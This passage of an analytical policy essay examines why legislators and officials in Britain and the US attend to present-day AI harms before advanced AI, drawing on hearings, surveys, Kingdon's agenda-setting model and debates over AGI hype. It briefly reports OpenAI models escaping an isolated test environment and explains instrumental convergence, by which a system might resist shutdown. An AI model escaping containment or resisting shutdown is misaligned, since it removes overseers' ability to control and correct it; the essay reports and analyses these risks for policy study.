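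### London and Washington in 2023

Britain changed its position within months in 2023. In March, Rishi Sunak's government published a white paper that left existing regulators to oversee how people used AI. On 24 May, Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street, and the official statement listed "existential threats" among the risks they had discussed. Two weeks later, he announced a summit on AI safety. In a speech in October, he described losing control of superintelligence as an unlikely but extreme risk, and added that people need not be "losing sleep over" it yet.

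The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration accepting that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberately or by accident. The governments also commissioned the international scientific review that Bengio leads, and Britain set up an institute to test advanced models. But the declaration was not legally binding, and by the end of 2025 Britain still had no general law on AI.

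These events don't show how much the Downing Street meeting itself mattered, because ChatGPT had already made AI front-page news and hundreds of researchers and executives signed a public warning about extinction from AI that same month. The meeting did at least give the heads of three companies a large part in explaining the risks to the prime minister, and those companies would be subject to any rules that followed.

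In Washington, attention to advanced AI began with a Senate hearing on 16 May 2023 (Digital Watch, *Oversight of AI*, 2023). The main witness was Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Senator Richard Blumenthal, the chairman, quoted Altman's earlier remark that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, then suggested that Altman might have been thinking of the effect on jobs. Altman had meant human survival, but he answered the question about jobs.

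Blumenthal's subcommittee returned to the subject in July. The witnesses were Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*). Amodei told the senators that within two or three years AI might help many more people carry out large biological attacks. In October President Biden ordered developers to tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the same figure as in the European draft a month later.

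From September to December 2023, the Senate's Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, and three colleagues held nine AI Insight Forums. Reporters could not attend, so the public record consists mostly of written statements and what participants said afterwards. Most of the forums dealt with topics such as jobs, elections, privacy and copyright. The eighth, on 6 December, was about extreme risks. *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* (Ng, 2023) called fears of catastrophe "vastly overhyped". Ng is a well-known AI researcher, but he also had money at stake because he runs a fund that starts AI companies.

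The four senators published their conclusions in May 2024, recommending that at least $32 billion a year be spent on AI research outside defence. They left the question of AGI to congressional committees, which they asked to agree on a definition, estimate how likely AGI was and how dangerous it would be, and then work out a policy.

### The swing of 2025

Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three weeks later governments met in Paris for the AI Action Summit, a successor to the Bletchley summit. Less than two weeks before the summit, Bengio's team had published the first full edition of its review, which included a section on loss of control. The summit concentrated on investment, access to AI, jobs and energy use. Vice President JD Vance told the delegates that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety. About 60 countries signed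 the closing statement, which praised the earlier summits but added no new measures against extreme risks. The United States and Britain refused to sign, and Britain complained that the statement did not deal with the harder questions of national security. That same week Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

In May, Cruz chaired another Senate hearing, "Winning the AI Race", where Altman testified again (Tech Policy Press, *Transcript*). Brad Smith of Microsoft told the senators that the contest with China would go to the country "whose technology is most broadly adopted in the rest of the world", a view on which the main danger from AI was that other countries might buy it from China.

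A month later, House members returned to superintelligence while discussing China. On 25 June the committee on the Chinese Communist Party heard from Mark Beall, a former Pentagon AI official who worked for an advocacy group. In written testimony published by the House, Beall argued that the United States was in two races with China. One was an ordinary race for commercial and military advantage, which he wanted America to win through deregulation and faster adoption. The other was a race to superintelligence, which "cannot be won – only survived", and which might call for a treaty. Beall said that superintelligence could destroy electrical grids and create incurable viruses, but offered no evidence beyond the fears of prizewinning scientists and of the people building the systems. He did, however, link those fears to China, which the committee already took seriously as a threat.

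Representative Dusty Johnson said the testimony had probably "scared the hell out of many of these committee members". Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat, announced that he was working on an AGI Safety Act, and Seth Moulton proposed an agreement like the Geneva Conventions. Jill Tokuda also asked her question about loss of control at this hearing. *Washington is waking up to AGI*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, called the members' grasp of the subject "unthinkable just months ago". It also mentioned a similar wave in the spring of 2023 and expressed hope that this one would last.

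That week the committee's chairman and Krishnamoorthi introduced a bill to stop the US government from using Chinese AI models. The bill was aimed at products already on the market. Congress was also considering a plan to discourage states from regulating AI for the next ten years. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the plan from a budget bill, after objections largely about children's safety, artists' rights and the powers of the states.

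On 23 July the White House published its AI Action Plan, which aimed mainly for faster innovation, more data centres and more exports of American AI. The public consultation before it had drawn more than 10,000 responses, including one in which Anthropic said it expected AI as capable as Nobel Prize winners in most fields by late 2026 or early 2027. The plan did not mention AGI, but it gave some attention to advanced systems. Officials were to test the most capable models for dangers such as help with biological weapons and cyberattacks, and the plan called for research on how to understand and control AI.

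In September 2025 California, the home of OpenAI and Anthropic, required the largest AI developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks. Under the law, those risks include a model escaping its developer's control.

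## Why do officials attend to present-day systems first?

American state legislatures considered more than 1,000 AI bills in 2025, and 38 states enacted about 100 new laws. Most of this work dealt with concrete problems, such as how state agencies should use AI and how to protect children, according to *More Than 1,000 AI Bills Later, Here's What States Are Actually Doing* (Jamison and Palacios Figueroa, 2026). Another survey of state bills, the International Center for Law & Economics' *Regulating the Tool or the Trouble?*, found that most state legislative activity does not regulate how AI systems are built. California's 2025 law on catastrophic risks is an exception.

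The simplest explanation is that officials deal with present-day systems because those systems exist. Until 2022 nearly all the AI in use was narrow, and scientists advising the Pentagon had told it to spend little on AGI, so an official who ignored AGI in 2017 was following expert advice. That explanation has weakened since ChatGPT's release, so other causes probably account for part of the pattern in recent years.

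Some possible causes, such as a shortage of time, keep officials away from research of every kind. These can explain a preference for present-day AI only if they reduce attention to future AI more than to present-day AI. Shortage of time is the best documented cause, but the division of government into sectors better explains the preference. The argument that psychological distance contributes is mostly conjecture.

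### Committees and sectors

Legislatures assign work to committees, and governments to ministries, largely by subject. An AI system already in use usually falls under an obvious subject. A bill on software that sets insurance premiums, for example, goes to people who have handled insurance for years and know which companies and consumer groups will want to testify. Loss of control of advanced AI doesn't fall under an obvious subject, so no committee or ministry is specifically responsible for it.

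Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff's *How New Issues Become Polarized* examines why some early AI laws split state legislators by party while others did not. The study was not about advanced AI, but its results show how much the treatment of an AI issue depends on the sector it involves.

A survey was emailed to 7,355 state legislators in December 2021. Only 129 offices, in 44 states, completed it, a response rate of about 2%. Republicans made up 65% of the sample, compared with 54% of all state legislators. Some 65% of respondents said it was better to start regulating AI now than to wait, and 73% considered AI's social and ethical risks a major concern. The parties largely agreed on both points.

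Democratic and Republican legislators disagreed when the questions named particular uses. Among Democrats, 51% thought the risks of police use of AI outweighed the benefits, compared with 18% of Republicans. The gap was about as wide for autonomous weapons, at 65% and 29%. The parties were almost level on driverless cars, at 28% and 31%. The sample included only about 43 Democrats, so small differences mean little, but the gaps on policing and weapons are large. Legislators seem to have judged AI partly by what they already thought about the sector using it.

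The case studies examine five laws that regulated how people use AI, chosen from 19 AI laws that states enacted between 2019 and 2022. Most of the 19 promoted AI, commissioned studies or built up the state's own capacity.

| Law | What it did | Sector | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho, 2019 | Opened the workings of software that assesses defendants before trial to public inspection | Criminal justice | Unanimous |
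| Illinois, 2019 | Made employers get applicants' consent before AI reviews their interview videos | Employment | Support from both parties |
| Illinois, 2021 | Made employers who let AI alone choose interviewees report applicants' race and ethnicity | Employment | A small group of Republicans opposed |
| Colorado, 2021 | Made insurers test their use of AI in pricing and report the results | Insurance | Split by party |
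| Colorado, 2022 | Paused new purchases of facial recognition by police and public schools | Policing and education | Some Republicans in favour |

Jacobson and her colleagues explain these differences partly by what they call subsystem shopping. A policy subsystem is the set of people and institutions that regularly deal with one area of policy, together with their usual view of the problem and their favourite remedies. A new issue like AI could fit into several subsystems. Its supporters can therefore shop around and attach it to the one where the politics suit them best. (The better-known term "venue shopping" refers to choosing an institution, such as a court or a particular committee.)

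In Colorado, the insurance bill entered a policy area with long-standing opposing sides. Ten insurance associations, two chambers of commerce and two insurance agents opposed it or asked for major changes, while twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported it. No academics testified, and the legislators voted along party lines. A year later, the facial recognition bill covered both policing and schools, which helped keep it out of the usual argument about crime. Six academics supported the bill and only two witnesses opposed it. Some Republicans who had spoken strongly against the insurance bill voted for this one.

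Supporters of the Idaho bill changed their argument during the debate. They first said the software was a source of racial bias, which opponents disputed. The sponsor, a Republican named Chaney, then argued that nobody could see how the software weighed each factor, and dropped a requirement to show that it was free of bias. A witness from the American Civil Liberties Union also described a 2017 lawsuit over Idaho's use of algorithms in Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes. The lawsuit interested legislators who had opposed the bill. By the end, they were talking more about how government should use AI and less about how courts should treat defendants.

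An AI issue can move from one sector to another, but it has to fit into some sector for officials to take it up. Mark Beall made superintelligence fit by presenting it to a House committee as a race with China. General-purpose AI, by contrast, did not at first fit into the European Union's draft law.

An important weakness of this evidence is that all five laws date from the year of ChatGPT's release or earlier, when legislators had little except narrow AI to regulate. The study also leaves out bills that failed. The cases show how existing sectors help legislation on narrow AI pass, but the claim that legislation on advanced AI stalls because it has no such sector is an inference.

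Congress provides some more direct evidence. In September 2026 Senator Ruben Gallego proposed a select committee on AI, a special panel for a subject that spans existing committees. Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, reports that some members privately disliked the idea because the panel might intrude on those committees' work. Most of Solender's sources still thought the proposal had wide support and a decent chance of happening.

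### Time and staff

A legislator's office can study only a few subjects closely. *Perspectives of California Legislators on Institutional Barriers and Facilitators*, a study of health policy, describes the growing number of bills in each session as one obstacle to using research. Badly coordinated deadlines also led to hasty decisions, and when staff left, offices lost people who knew where to find good evidence.

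Lack of time probably discourages officials from taking up advanced AI more than narrow AI, because familiar problems take less work to understand. An Illinois committee approved a 2019 bill on the use of AI in job interviews without debate or witnesses. It is easy to see why applicants should know that software is judging their interviews. An office would need weeks of reading, and some way of choosing between experts who disagree, to decide whether AI might soon automate AI research and what a law could do about it.

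The top Democrat on a congressional committee made this argument unusually frankly to Solender. Speaking anonymously, the lawmaker said "it would be a waste" to have staff learn about AI extensively when a select committee could "do that work for me". The lawmaker was both complaining about the amount of work and giving a reason to divide it, but until such a committee exists, nobody does it.

However, a shortage of time and staff cannot be the deciding factor. California passed its law on catastrophic risks even though its legislators complained about a lack of time. Congress has far more staff than any state legislature and had passed nothing comparable by then.

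### Voters and elections

Politicians have more to gain from helping people who know they need help. Someone who loses benefits because of a faulty algorithm can call a representative, and may vote for one who fixes the problem. The people who would benefit from preventing a catastrophe in 2035 don't know who they are, and if prevention works, they won't see what they were spared. But if the preventive rules slow down a local employer, voters feel the effects before the next election.

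Organised groups also have more reason to lobby about systems that threaten them now. In Idaho, software that helped courts release defendants without bail threatened companies that insure bail payments. Jacobson and colleagues found that the head of those companies' trade association was central to drafting the state's law on the software. An established industry thus helped to regulate a newer one, although industry lobbying is usually associated with resistance to regulation. Superintelligence might threaten many industries, but few can yet point to business lost to it.

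*Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (Schiff, 2024) compared about 4.9 million public tweets on AI from 2017 to 2019 with 1,477 tweets by members of Congress. Rises in public attention to AI tended to come before rises in congressional attention. This held only for AI in general and for its economic side. Public discussion of the ethics of AI did not predict what members tweeted.

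Members also raised ethics in 28% of their AI tweets, compared with 5% for the public. This is some evidence against the theory that politicians work on bias and privacy because voters demand it. But Twitter users don't represent voters well, and a member may respond to one well-publicised victim without any general public demand. Schiff also warns that the method can do little to establish cause. The study had no separate theme for AI safety, so it doesn't directly compare present and future risks.

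In September 2026, the House had only four working days left before the November election. The Speaker, Mike Johnson, planned a vote on a bill about data centres, which are large buildings with voters living nearby. But several Democrats were already promising to make AI regulation a priority in 2027 and blaming Republicans for inaction. A future danger can therefore also be useful in an election if a party can accuse its opponents of ignoring it. Electoral pressure is a plausible reason for officials to attend to present-day systems first, but these events do not show whether they wanted votes or had other reasons for working on a visible problem.

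### Kingdon's three streams

In 1984 the political scientist John Kingdon published a more general account of agenda-setting, the process by which some problems get officials' attention and others do not. He drew on interviews with people who worked on health and transport policy in Washington. In Kingdon's model, three streams run largely independently of each other:

- The problem stream consists of conditions that officials have come to regard as problems. A bad condition can last for years without anyone thinking the government should act. Attention often follows a worsening statistic, a disaster, or complaints about an existing programme.
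- The policy stream consists of proposals that specialists develop and argue over, sometimes long before a politician wants one. The survivors tend to be workable, affordable and acceptable to the people who would have to approve them.
- The political stream includes elections, changes of government, the public mood and pressure from organised groups.

When the streams come together, a "policy window" opens and a subject has a real chance of leading to action. Windows often close quickly, so advocates do better if they already have a proposal.

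A harm that has not happened carries little weight in the first stream, because there are no victims to count and no failing programme to complain about. In the Idaho debate, for example, a defence lawyer dismissed bias in the court software as "a theoretical potential problem" compared with the unfairness of the existing bail system. The Medicaid lawsuit then gave legislators a real case of trouble with algorithms in their own state. Advocates worried about advanced AI have had plenty of statistics on capability, such as the growth in computing power that Greg Brockman showed Congress in 2018. But a legislator has to accept a further argument to conclude that more capable machines could injure people.

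A warning can sometimes draw officials' attention without a disaster. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic after four months, wrote that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Several current employees publicly agreed. Solender reports that dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats, then called for urgent action.

In Kingdon's terms, the subject had gained attention as a problem, but the policy and politics streams were less favourable. Members of Congress had many proposals, from a compulsory "kill switch" to a ban on superintelligence, but had not agreed on one. The Republican leaders who controlled both chambers showed no sign of urgency.

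Kingdon's model is a good way to organise such events but proves little about them, because almost any success or failure can be described afterwards as streams that did or did not meet. It does make the useful prediction that a real accident should raise attention to advanced AI more than another forecast would. The incidents of 2026 offer a chance to test this prediction.

### Credibility

An official who can't check a forecast about AI has to judge the person making it, so a very alarming prediction may count against the speaker. The anonymous senior Democrat thought Coxon was wrong and told Solender that when people bring the lawmaker such extreme predictions, it "usually undermines their credibility". The lawmaker also conceded that Congress needed "a better handle" on AI.

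This is one person's reaction, and dozens of colleagues responded to the same warning by asking for action. Coxon had given up shares in Anthropic by leaving, which may have made the warning more believable. An extreme prediction can evidently win some officials' attention and lose others', but a single quotation doesn't show how common each reaction is.

Past exaggeration may make officials more suspicious of AI companies' claims. One national security practitioner in the survey by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues complained that AI companies keep saying "everything is possible" although their models "fail drastically" in security work today. Someone who has watched a product fail will probably discount its maker's forecast of superintelligence. Such distrust would affect predictions about advanced AI more than complaints about a hiring tool, because an investigator can examine the tool.

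But officials can regard present-day harms as speculative too, as the Idaho lawyer did. They are also open to some experts. In the survey of state legislators, members of both parties on average ranked academics second among seven groups to consult on AI's ethical and social effects. Republicans gave more weight than Democrats to private companies. Officials' reactions to a warning therefore probably depend on who gives it as well as what it predicts, although the survey did not test how legislators would react to the same warning from different people.

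### Missing expertise

Judging where AI is heading takes technical knowledge that many government offices lack. When Tkeshelashvili and colleagues asked practitioners to describe the most significant gap in their community's understanding of AI, many pointed to a shortage of people who could assess the technology. One wrote of a "lack of technical expertise among senior officials", and another said the government depended on industry and had "no independent capacity for evaluation". Others wanted the government to be able to test AI systems itself rather than rely on sellers' claims.

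Officials who lack expertise in AI may prefer problems where they can draw on expertise from another field. An insurance regulator already knows how to look for discrimination in prices, whether a clerk or a computer set them. No established agency has decades of experience with systems more capable than people. This would help explain why officials can regulate an algorithm they don't fully understand while putting off a decision about AGI.

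The survey answers are better evidence of a shortage than of this consequence. The question asked people to name a gap, so it invited criticism. The team used language models to help find themes, then read the answers themselves, but did not publish a count for this theme. Some respondents also thought their leaders overestimated AI. Better expertise would presumably correct both overestimates and underestimates, so it might leave some officials less worried about advanced AI.

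The Institute for Security and Technology's survey report, *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), offers a possible example of the effect. Although 87% of respondents believed AI could infer sensitive information from openly available data, only 6% put this among their top three threats. The institute suggests that a lack of technical expertise may be partly responsible. A simpler explanation is that respondents could choose only three threats and thought others were worse. Nearly all of them had worked on AI policy, so they are a poor sample for studying the effects of ignorance.

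Experts can also direct officials' attention away from advanced AI, as JASON did in its advice to the Pentagon. If more experts had worked in government in 2017, more people would probably have given the same advice.

The shortage is also partly a political choice. In the survey of state legislators, Republicans were about 31 percentage points less supportive than Democrats of building government's capacity and expertise in AI. Some legislators may know that the government lacks expertise and still not want to pay for a larger bureaucracy.

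### Distance and disbelief

Psychologists use the term "psychological distance" for how far away an event seems in time, place or likelihood. People tend to think about distant events more abstractly, which could make AGI feel less urgent than a wrongful arrest even to an official who accepts that both matter. A practitioner in the national security survey similarly wrote that the American security establishment "does not yet feel the AGI".

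Most of the psychological research concerns ordinary people making everyday choices, and there is little evidence on officials who work on AI. When Hatz and colleagues gave local officials a one-sentence reminder about the year 2100, the officials' views of AI hardly changed. In Idaho, Chaney asked fellow legislators to imagine life in 2054 while arguing for rules on software that courts could already use. The bill later passed unanimously. An argument about the distant future can still be useful, at least when the action it supports is small and immediate.

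There is more evidence for plain disbelief as an explanation. Barbara Comstock told a House hearing in 2018 that AGI was decades away, and the anonymous Democrat thought Coxon was mistaken. Others may accept that AGI is possible but expect plenty of warning. One practitioner wrote of the security community, "They think they have time to act, react, and plan." Neither view has to come from a psychological bias, since it would be reasonable to deal with facial recognition first if AGI were 50 years away.

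People who expect AGI can still put nearer problems first. The practitioners expected it soon but worried most about people misusing AI.

### Are these obstacles peculiar to AI?

Several of these reasons recur in research on how governments use evidence. *A systematic review of barriers to and facilitators of the use of evidence* (Oliver, Innvar and colleagues, 2014) covered 145 studies from more than 59 countries, mostly about health. The most common barrier was difficulty getting access to research, reported in 63 studies. Unclear, irrelevant or unreliable findings were a barrier in 54, poor timing or lack of opportunity in 42, policymakers' weak research skills in 26, and cost in 25.

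Later work has similar findings. *Research evidence communication for policy-makers* covers 13 studies of policymakers' own views. Lack of access to information and lack of relevance each appeared in eight of them. *Embedding rapid reviews in health policy and systems decision-making* covers 21 quick summaries of evidence for governments in poorer countries. About half recorded barriers to involving officials in the work, most often officials' limited time, attendance or attention.

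Shortages of time and expertise are ordinary problems of government, and they would slow work on advanced AI even if every official took it seriously. Relevance may be a particular difficulty, because a committee that has to amend a bill by Friday can do little with a forecast of AGI unless someone explains how it bears on the bill.

The reviews are much weaker evidence on how important each barrier is. Oliver and colleagues counted how many studies mentioned a barrier, which doesn't measure its effect. Most of the studies relied on what people said in interviews and surveys. Researchers often outnumbered policymakers in the studies that included both, and academics may well think the problem is that officials can't find or understand academic work. Oliver and colleagues were also suspicious that such different countries and subjects produced such similar answers, and suggested that similar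 research methods might be the reason.

When work began on *Use of research evidence in legislatures* (Ouimet, Beaumier and colleagues, 2023), researchers had studied legislatures less than other parts of government, and nobody had systematically reviewed how lawmakers use research. Studies of health ministries are an imperfect guide to Congress because its members also have to win elections.

The interviews and surveys probably understate political motives as well. Only 12 of the 145 studies reviewed by Oliver and colleagues discussed political pressures, finances and competing priorities, but few officials would admit to ignoring good evidence to stay in office. The California study found that political calculation often outweighed research, especially on controversial subjects. Such calculation could delay action on advanced AI, but it could equally delay action on present-day systems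 such as police facial recognition.

The reviews cannot explain why officials would choose one AI problem over another. Unlike most subjects in health policy, advanced AI has no long-established department responsible for it and no regular count of the people it has harmed. A health minister can check whether a disease is getting worse by asking hospitals how many patients they treated last month.

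## Is the focus on present-day AI a mistake?

Some critics say officials ignore advanced AI and will be unprepared for it. Others say officials listen too much to talk of AGI, often from people who sell AI, and neglect the harm that AI already does. Both could be right, because the legislators who write rules for hiring software are mostly not the people who plan national strategy. But the second complaint relied partly on a view of AI's limits from early 2025 that has not held up well.

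### The case against planning for AGI

In *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent*, an article in the online magazine Tech Policy Press, Salvaggio (2025) accused policymakers of adopting the technology companies' goals. The main evidence was a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), which had also reported researchers' doubts about superintelligence to the White House in 2016. Of the respondents, 76% thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI, and 77% would rather design systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit than pursue AGI directly.

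Salvaggio thinks AGI is a bad goal for policy even if it is possible. Since AGI has no agreed definition, almost any new product can pass for a step towards it. In one interview, a former White House AI adviser and a journalist went through about half a dozen definitions and ended with systems that can replace people in cognitively demanding jobs. Salvaggio points out that this could describe a calculator. People can also use hopes for AGI to excuse delay, for example by accepting rising energy use now because they expect AGI to solve climate change later. Salvaggio advises officials to ask for specific goals and to consult the people AI affects, such as trade unions.

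The survey can't support all of this. AAAI (2025) received 475 responses, about two-thirds of them from academics, but respondents chose which topics to answer. Only 55% answered the questions on reasoning and 36% those on hype, so the 76% is probably of far fewer than 475 people. The question was also about one method of reaching AGI, not about when AGI might arrive. Someone can doubt that method and still be very worried. Stuart Russell, for example, criticised the "vast investments in scaling", as TechSpot reported, but also co-chaired the AAAI chapter that called it morally wrong to build AI with a significant chance of wiping out humanity.

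An earlier survey, from 2023, did ask about dates. Nearly 3,000 researchers gave "high-level machine intelligence" a 25% chance of arriving by the early 2030s and a 50% chance by 2047, according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* from the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications. Their answers fit Salvaggio's claim that most researchers did not think AGI was imminent, but a one-in-four chance within about ten years is a good reason to prepare.

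Salvaggio also offers little evidence that policymakers were acting as if AGI were imminent. The only policymaker quoted on the subject had already left office. Ten months later, only about 4% of members of Congress had taken AGI seriously in public.

The AAAI panel worked between summer 2024 and spring 2025. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* lists weaknesses the panel saw in models of that time, including poor long-term planning and an inability to keep learning. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that leading systems had reached gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad questions. Within a year, the coding tasks that AI agents could reliably finish had grown from those that take a programmer under ten minutes to those that take about half an hour. By late 2026 the best models were doing research-level work.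 An official who took the survey to mean that little would change soon was badly misled.

The respondents may still be right in a narrow sense. Bengio and colleagues attribute a growing share of the progress to techniques that developers apply after a model's initial training, such as letting it use more computing power before it answers. This arguably isn't what "scaling up current AI approaches" meant. But officials have to deal with what the models can do, whichever method produced it.

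The argument has since shifted towards philosophy. After *Nature* published a commentary declaring that AGI had arrived, Salvaggio (2026) objected in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* that the claim relied on a theory of mind that judges a machine by its behaviour. The objection may be sound, but a minister responsible for the power grid mainly needs to know whether a model can break into its systems.

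### Is AGI too vague to be useful?

*Stop Obsessing Over AGI* (2025), published by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, makes a narrower objection. It praises the White House for leaving the term out of its July 2025 AI Action Plan, and calls AGI an arbitrary label that may matter to industry insiders but can't be used to answer the main questions about how a country should develop and use AI. It also argues that alarming predictions worry students and parents and pressure educators to adopt AI quickly, which brings AI companies more users, data and revenue.

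This is a good reason to avoid the term "AGI", but a much weaker reason to ignore advanced AI. The same Action Plan directed officials to test whether the most capable models could help with biological weapons and cyberattacks. The European Union regulates such models by the amount of computing used to train them, so it doesn't have to decide whether any of them is AGI. A vague term does the most damage when a law depends on it, as the proposed American ban on superintelligence does. In 2026 CNAS published another article, by different writers, titled "Washington Can't Afford to Ignore AI's Warning Shot", after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated test environment. Officials could respond to the escape without defining AGI.

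Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance, rejects the concept altogether. *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), an article in the Journal of Cyber Policy, has the subtitle "The illusion that distorts and distracts digital governance". The Internet Governance Project's *Did AGI Write This Paper* (2024), which introduced an early version, lists three fallacies that Mueller finds in predictions of extinction:

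- that a machine could have a general intelligence like a human's
- that machines would have humanlike goals, including a wish to survive
- that superior calculating ability would give a machine great power.

The second point identifies a real weakness in popular accounts, which often give machines the motives of film villains. But the more careful argument for worrying doesn't assume humanlike motives. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) explain it through "instrumental convergence", the idea that some intermediate goals are useful for almost any final goal. A system pursuing a goal is less likely to achieve it if somebody switches the system off, so it might resist being switched off even without any fear of death. Experiments would have to show whether real systems will behave like this, and the answer doesn't depend on whether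 their intelligence is "general". A person could also misuse AI to design a dangerous virus, even if the AI had no goals of its own.

### Do companies gain when officials look far ahead?

*AGI Hype*, an essay on an online forum, argues that AI companies benefit when officials worry about AGI. The essay compares four possibilities:

| | Officials regulate narrow AI | Officials prepare for AGI |
|---|---|---|
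| AGI arrives | Society is caught by surprise; effect on companies unclear | Rules may be relevant; effect on companies unclear |
| AGI does not arrive | Rules limit the companies' power | Companies sell ordinary AI under loose rules |

If AGI doesn't arrive, AI companies do much better when officials have spent their time on it and neglected copyright, transparency and market power. Nobody knows how the companies will fare if it does arrive, so a company that cares only about profit should encourage talk of AGI. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, makes the related argument in *The AGI Mythology* that the promise of AGI tilts many debates about AI's effects on society.

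Rules for the most advanced models tend to cover models already on sale, and the proposed ban on superintelligence might outlaw some of them. This casts doubt on the table's assumption that rules meant for AGI would leave today's products alone. Swoboda and colleagues argue that scaring officials would be a risky way to avoid regulation, because frightened officials are likely to regulate more. The AAAI chapter that Russell co-chaired also expresses doubt that companies benefit from telling people their product could end humanity.

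The charge is more convincing when companies present AGI as a prize. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) attributes the unprecedented investment and political attention that AGI has attracted to inflated promises that it will transform civilisation. *AGI Hype* adds that governments that see AGI as a strategic asset may put safety second to avoid losing a race. Some members of Congress, for example, took AGI seriously but worried only about losing to China. An official may well want fewer rules after hearing mainly about the race, but may want more after hearing mainly about loss of control.

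The essay's author admits that no one can prove what the companies intend. When a reader asked whether the advice would change if AGI were close, the author replied that officials shouldn't rely on the industry's word alone and should weigh research from the whole field before dividing their effort between near and distant risks. That advice is sensible whatever the companies' motives are.

### Do warnings of extinction crowd out present harms?

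In June 2023 Nature published an editorial headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the editorial, criticises it as dismissive. According to Swoboda and colleagues, the editorial mainly argued that talk of doomsday encourages countries to race each other and lets a small group of technology executives dominate the discussion. Other critics add that politicians can use distant dangers to excuse their failure to deal with bias, misinformation and invasions of privacy.

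Swoboda and colleagues found little sign in politicians' actions that talk of extinction had distracted them from present harms. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. President Biden's executive order dealt with bias, fraud and lost jobs as well as the most powerful models. These examples show that present harms stayed on the agenda, but not how much more governments would have done about them if nobody had mentioned extinction. Swoboda and colleagues accept that some distraction is possible. One of the paper's seven authors works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks.

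In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether reading about existential risk distracts the public from AI's immediate harms. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, mostly Americans but including 1,500 Britons. One group read five news headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the writing would not differ between groups. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how great their impact would be.

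The table shows how reading about existential threats changed the average ratings. Because Hoes and Gilardi tested many hypotheses, they corrected for the greater chance of a false positive.

| Rating | Experiment | Change | Significant after correction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | February | +0.28 on a 5-point scale | Yes |
| | June | +0.25 on a 5-point scale | Yes |
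| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | February | +0.18 on a 5-point scale | Yes |
| | June | +0.12 on a 5-point scale | No |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | May | +0.36 on a 10-point scale | No |
| | June | +0.07 on a 10-point scale | No |
| Impact of immediate harm | May | −0.42 on a 10-point scale | Narrowly missed |
| | June | +0.11 on a 10-point scale | No |

The only sign of distraction was the lower impact rating in May, which did not recur in June with a larger American sample. Participants in every June group also thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harm than existential harm. Reading a few alarming headlines evidently doesn't stop people from caring about bias or misinformation.

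Officials face a different problem because their time is limited. A survey participant can rate every danger as serious, but a committee that holds a hearing on superintelligence can't use the same afternoon for facial recognition. The first two experiments also asked people to rank outcomes, which is closer to an official's choice, but the article focuses on the ratings. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly treats the finding as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open the effect on institutions' agendas, funding and regulatory attention.

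At least one institution has dropped present-day subjects. The 2025 edition of the international review chaired by Bengio covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects. The 2026 edition left them out to concentrate on risks from the most capable systems. Bengio and colleagues say they wanted to complement other work, including that of a new United Nations scientific panel. This division of labour is reasonable if the UN panel covers the omitted subjects, but an official who reads only this review will now learn less about bias.

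### The cost of waiting

The complaint that officials neglect advanced AI depends mainly on an argument about timing that David Collingridge published in 1980. He wrote that early in a technology's life, "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen" (quoted in *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights*, 2025). By the time a government can see the harm, businesses and public services depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. Lawmaking is also slower than product development, a difficulty that *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) calls the "pacing problem".

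The European Union ran into both difficulties with general-purpose AI. In 2021, governments considered exempting it from the AI Act. Two years later, they were negotiating rules for it, and many millions of people were already using it.

Bengio and colleagues describe a related "evidence dilemma", in which AI's capabilities grow quickly but good evidence about its risks arrives slowly. If officials wait for conclusive data, they may leave people exposed to serious harm. If they act early, they may lock in measures that don't work. Collingridge's argument is about technology becoming hard to change, and the evidence dilemma extends this concern to bad rules.

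Neither dilemma proves that governments should regulate advanced AI now. *The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025) suggests two ways out: keeping rules flexible or studying possible futures early. Collingridge didn't think the dilemma was hopeless either. A common response, which *Ethics Readiness of Technology* (2025) traces partly to him, is to keep the technology itself easy to change so that society can fix mistakes as it finds them.

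*Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) makes a stronger case for early action by comparing AI to a pandemic. Closing borders works best before a disease has spread, so the case for it can be strongest when the least is known about the disease. The comparison is imperfect because governments have seen many epidemics and know roughly how they develop, whereas nobody has seen a large-scale loss of control of AI.

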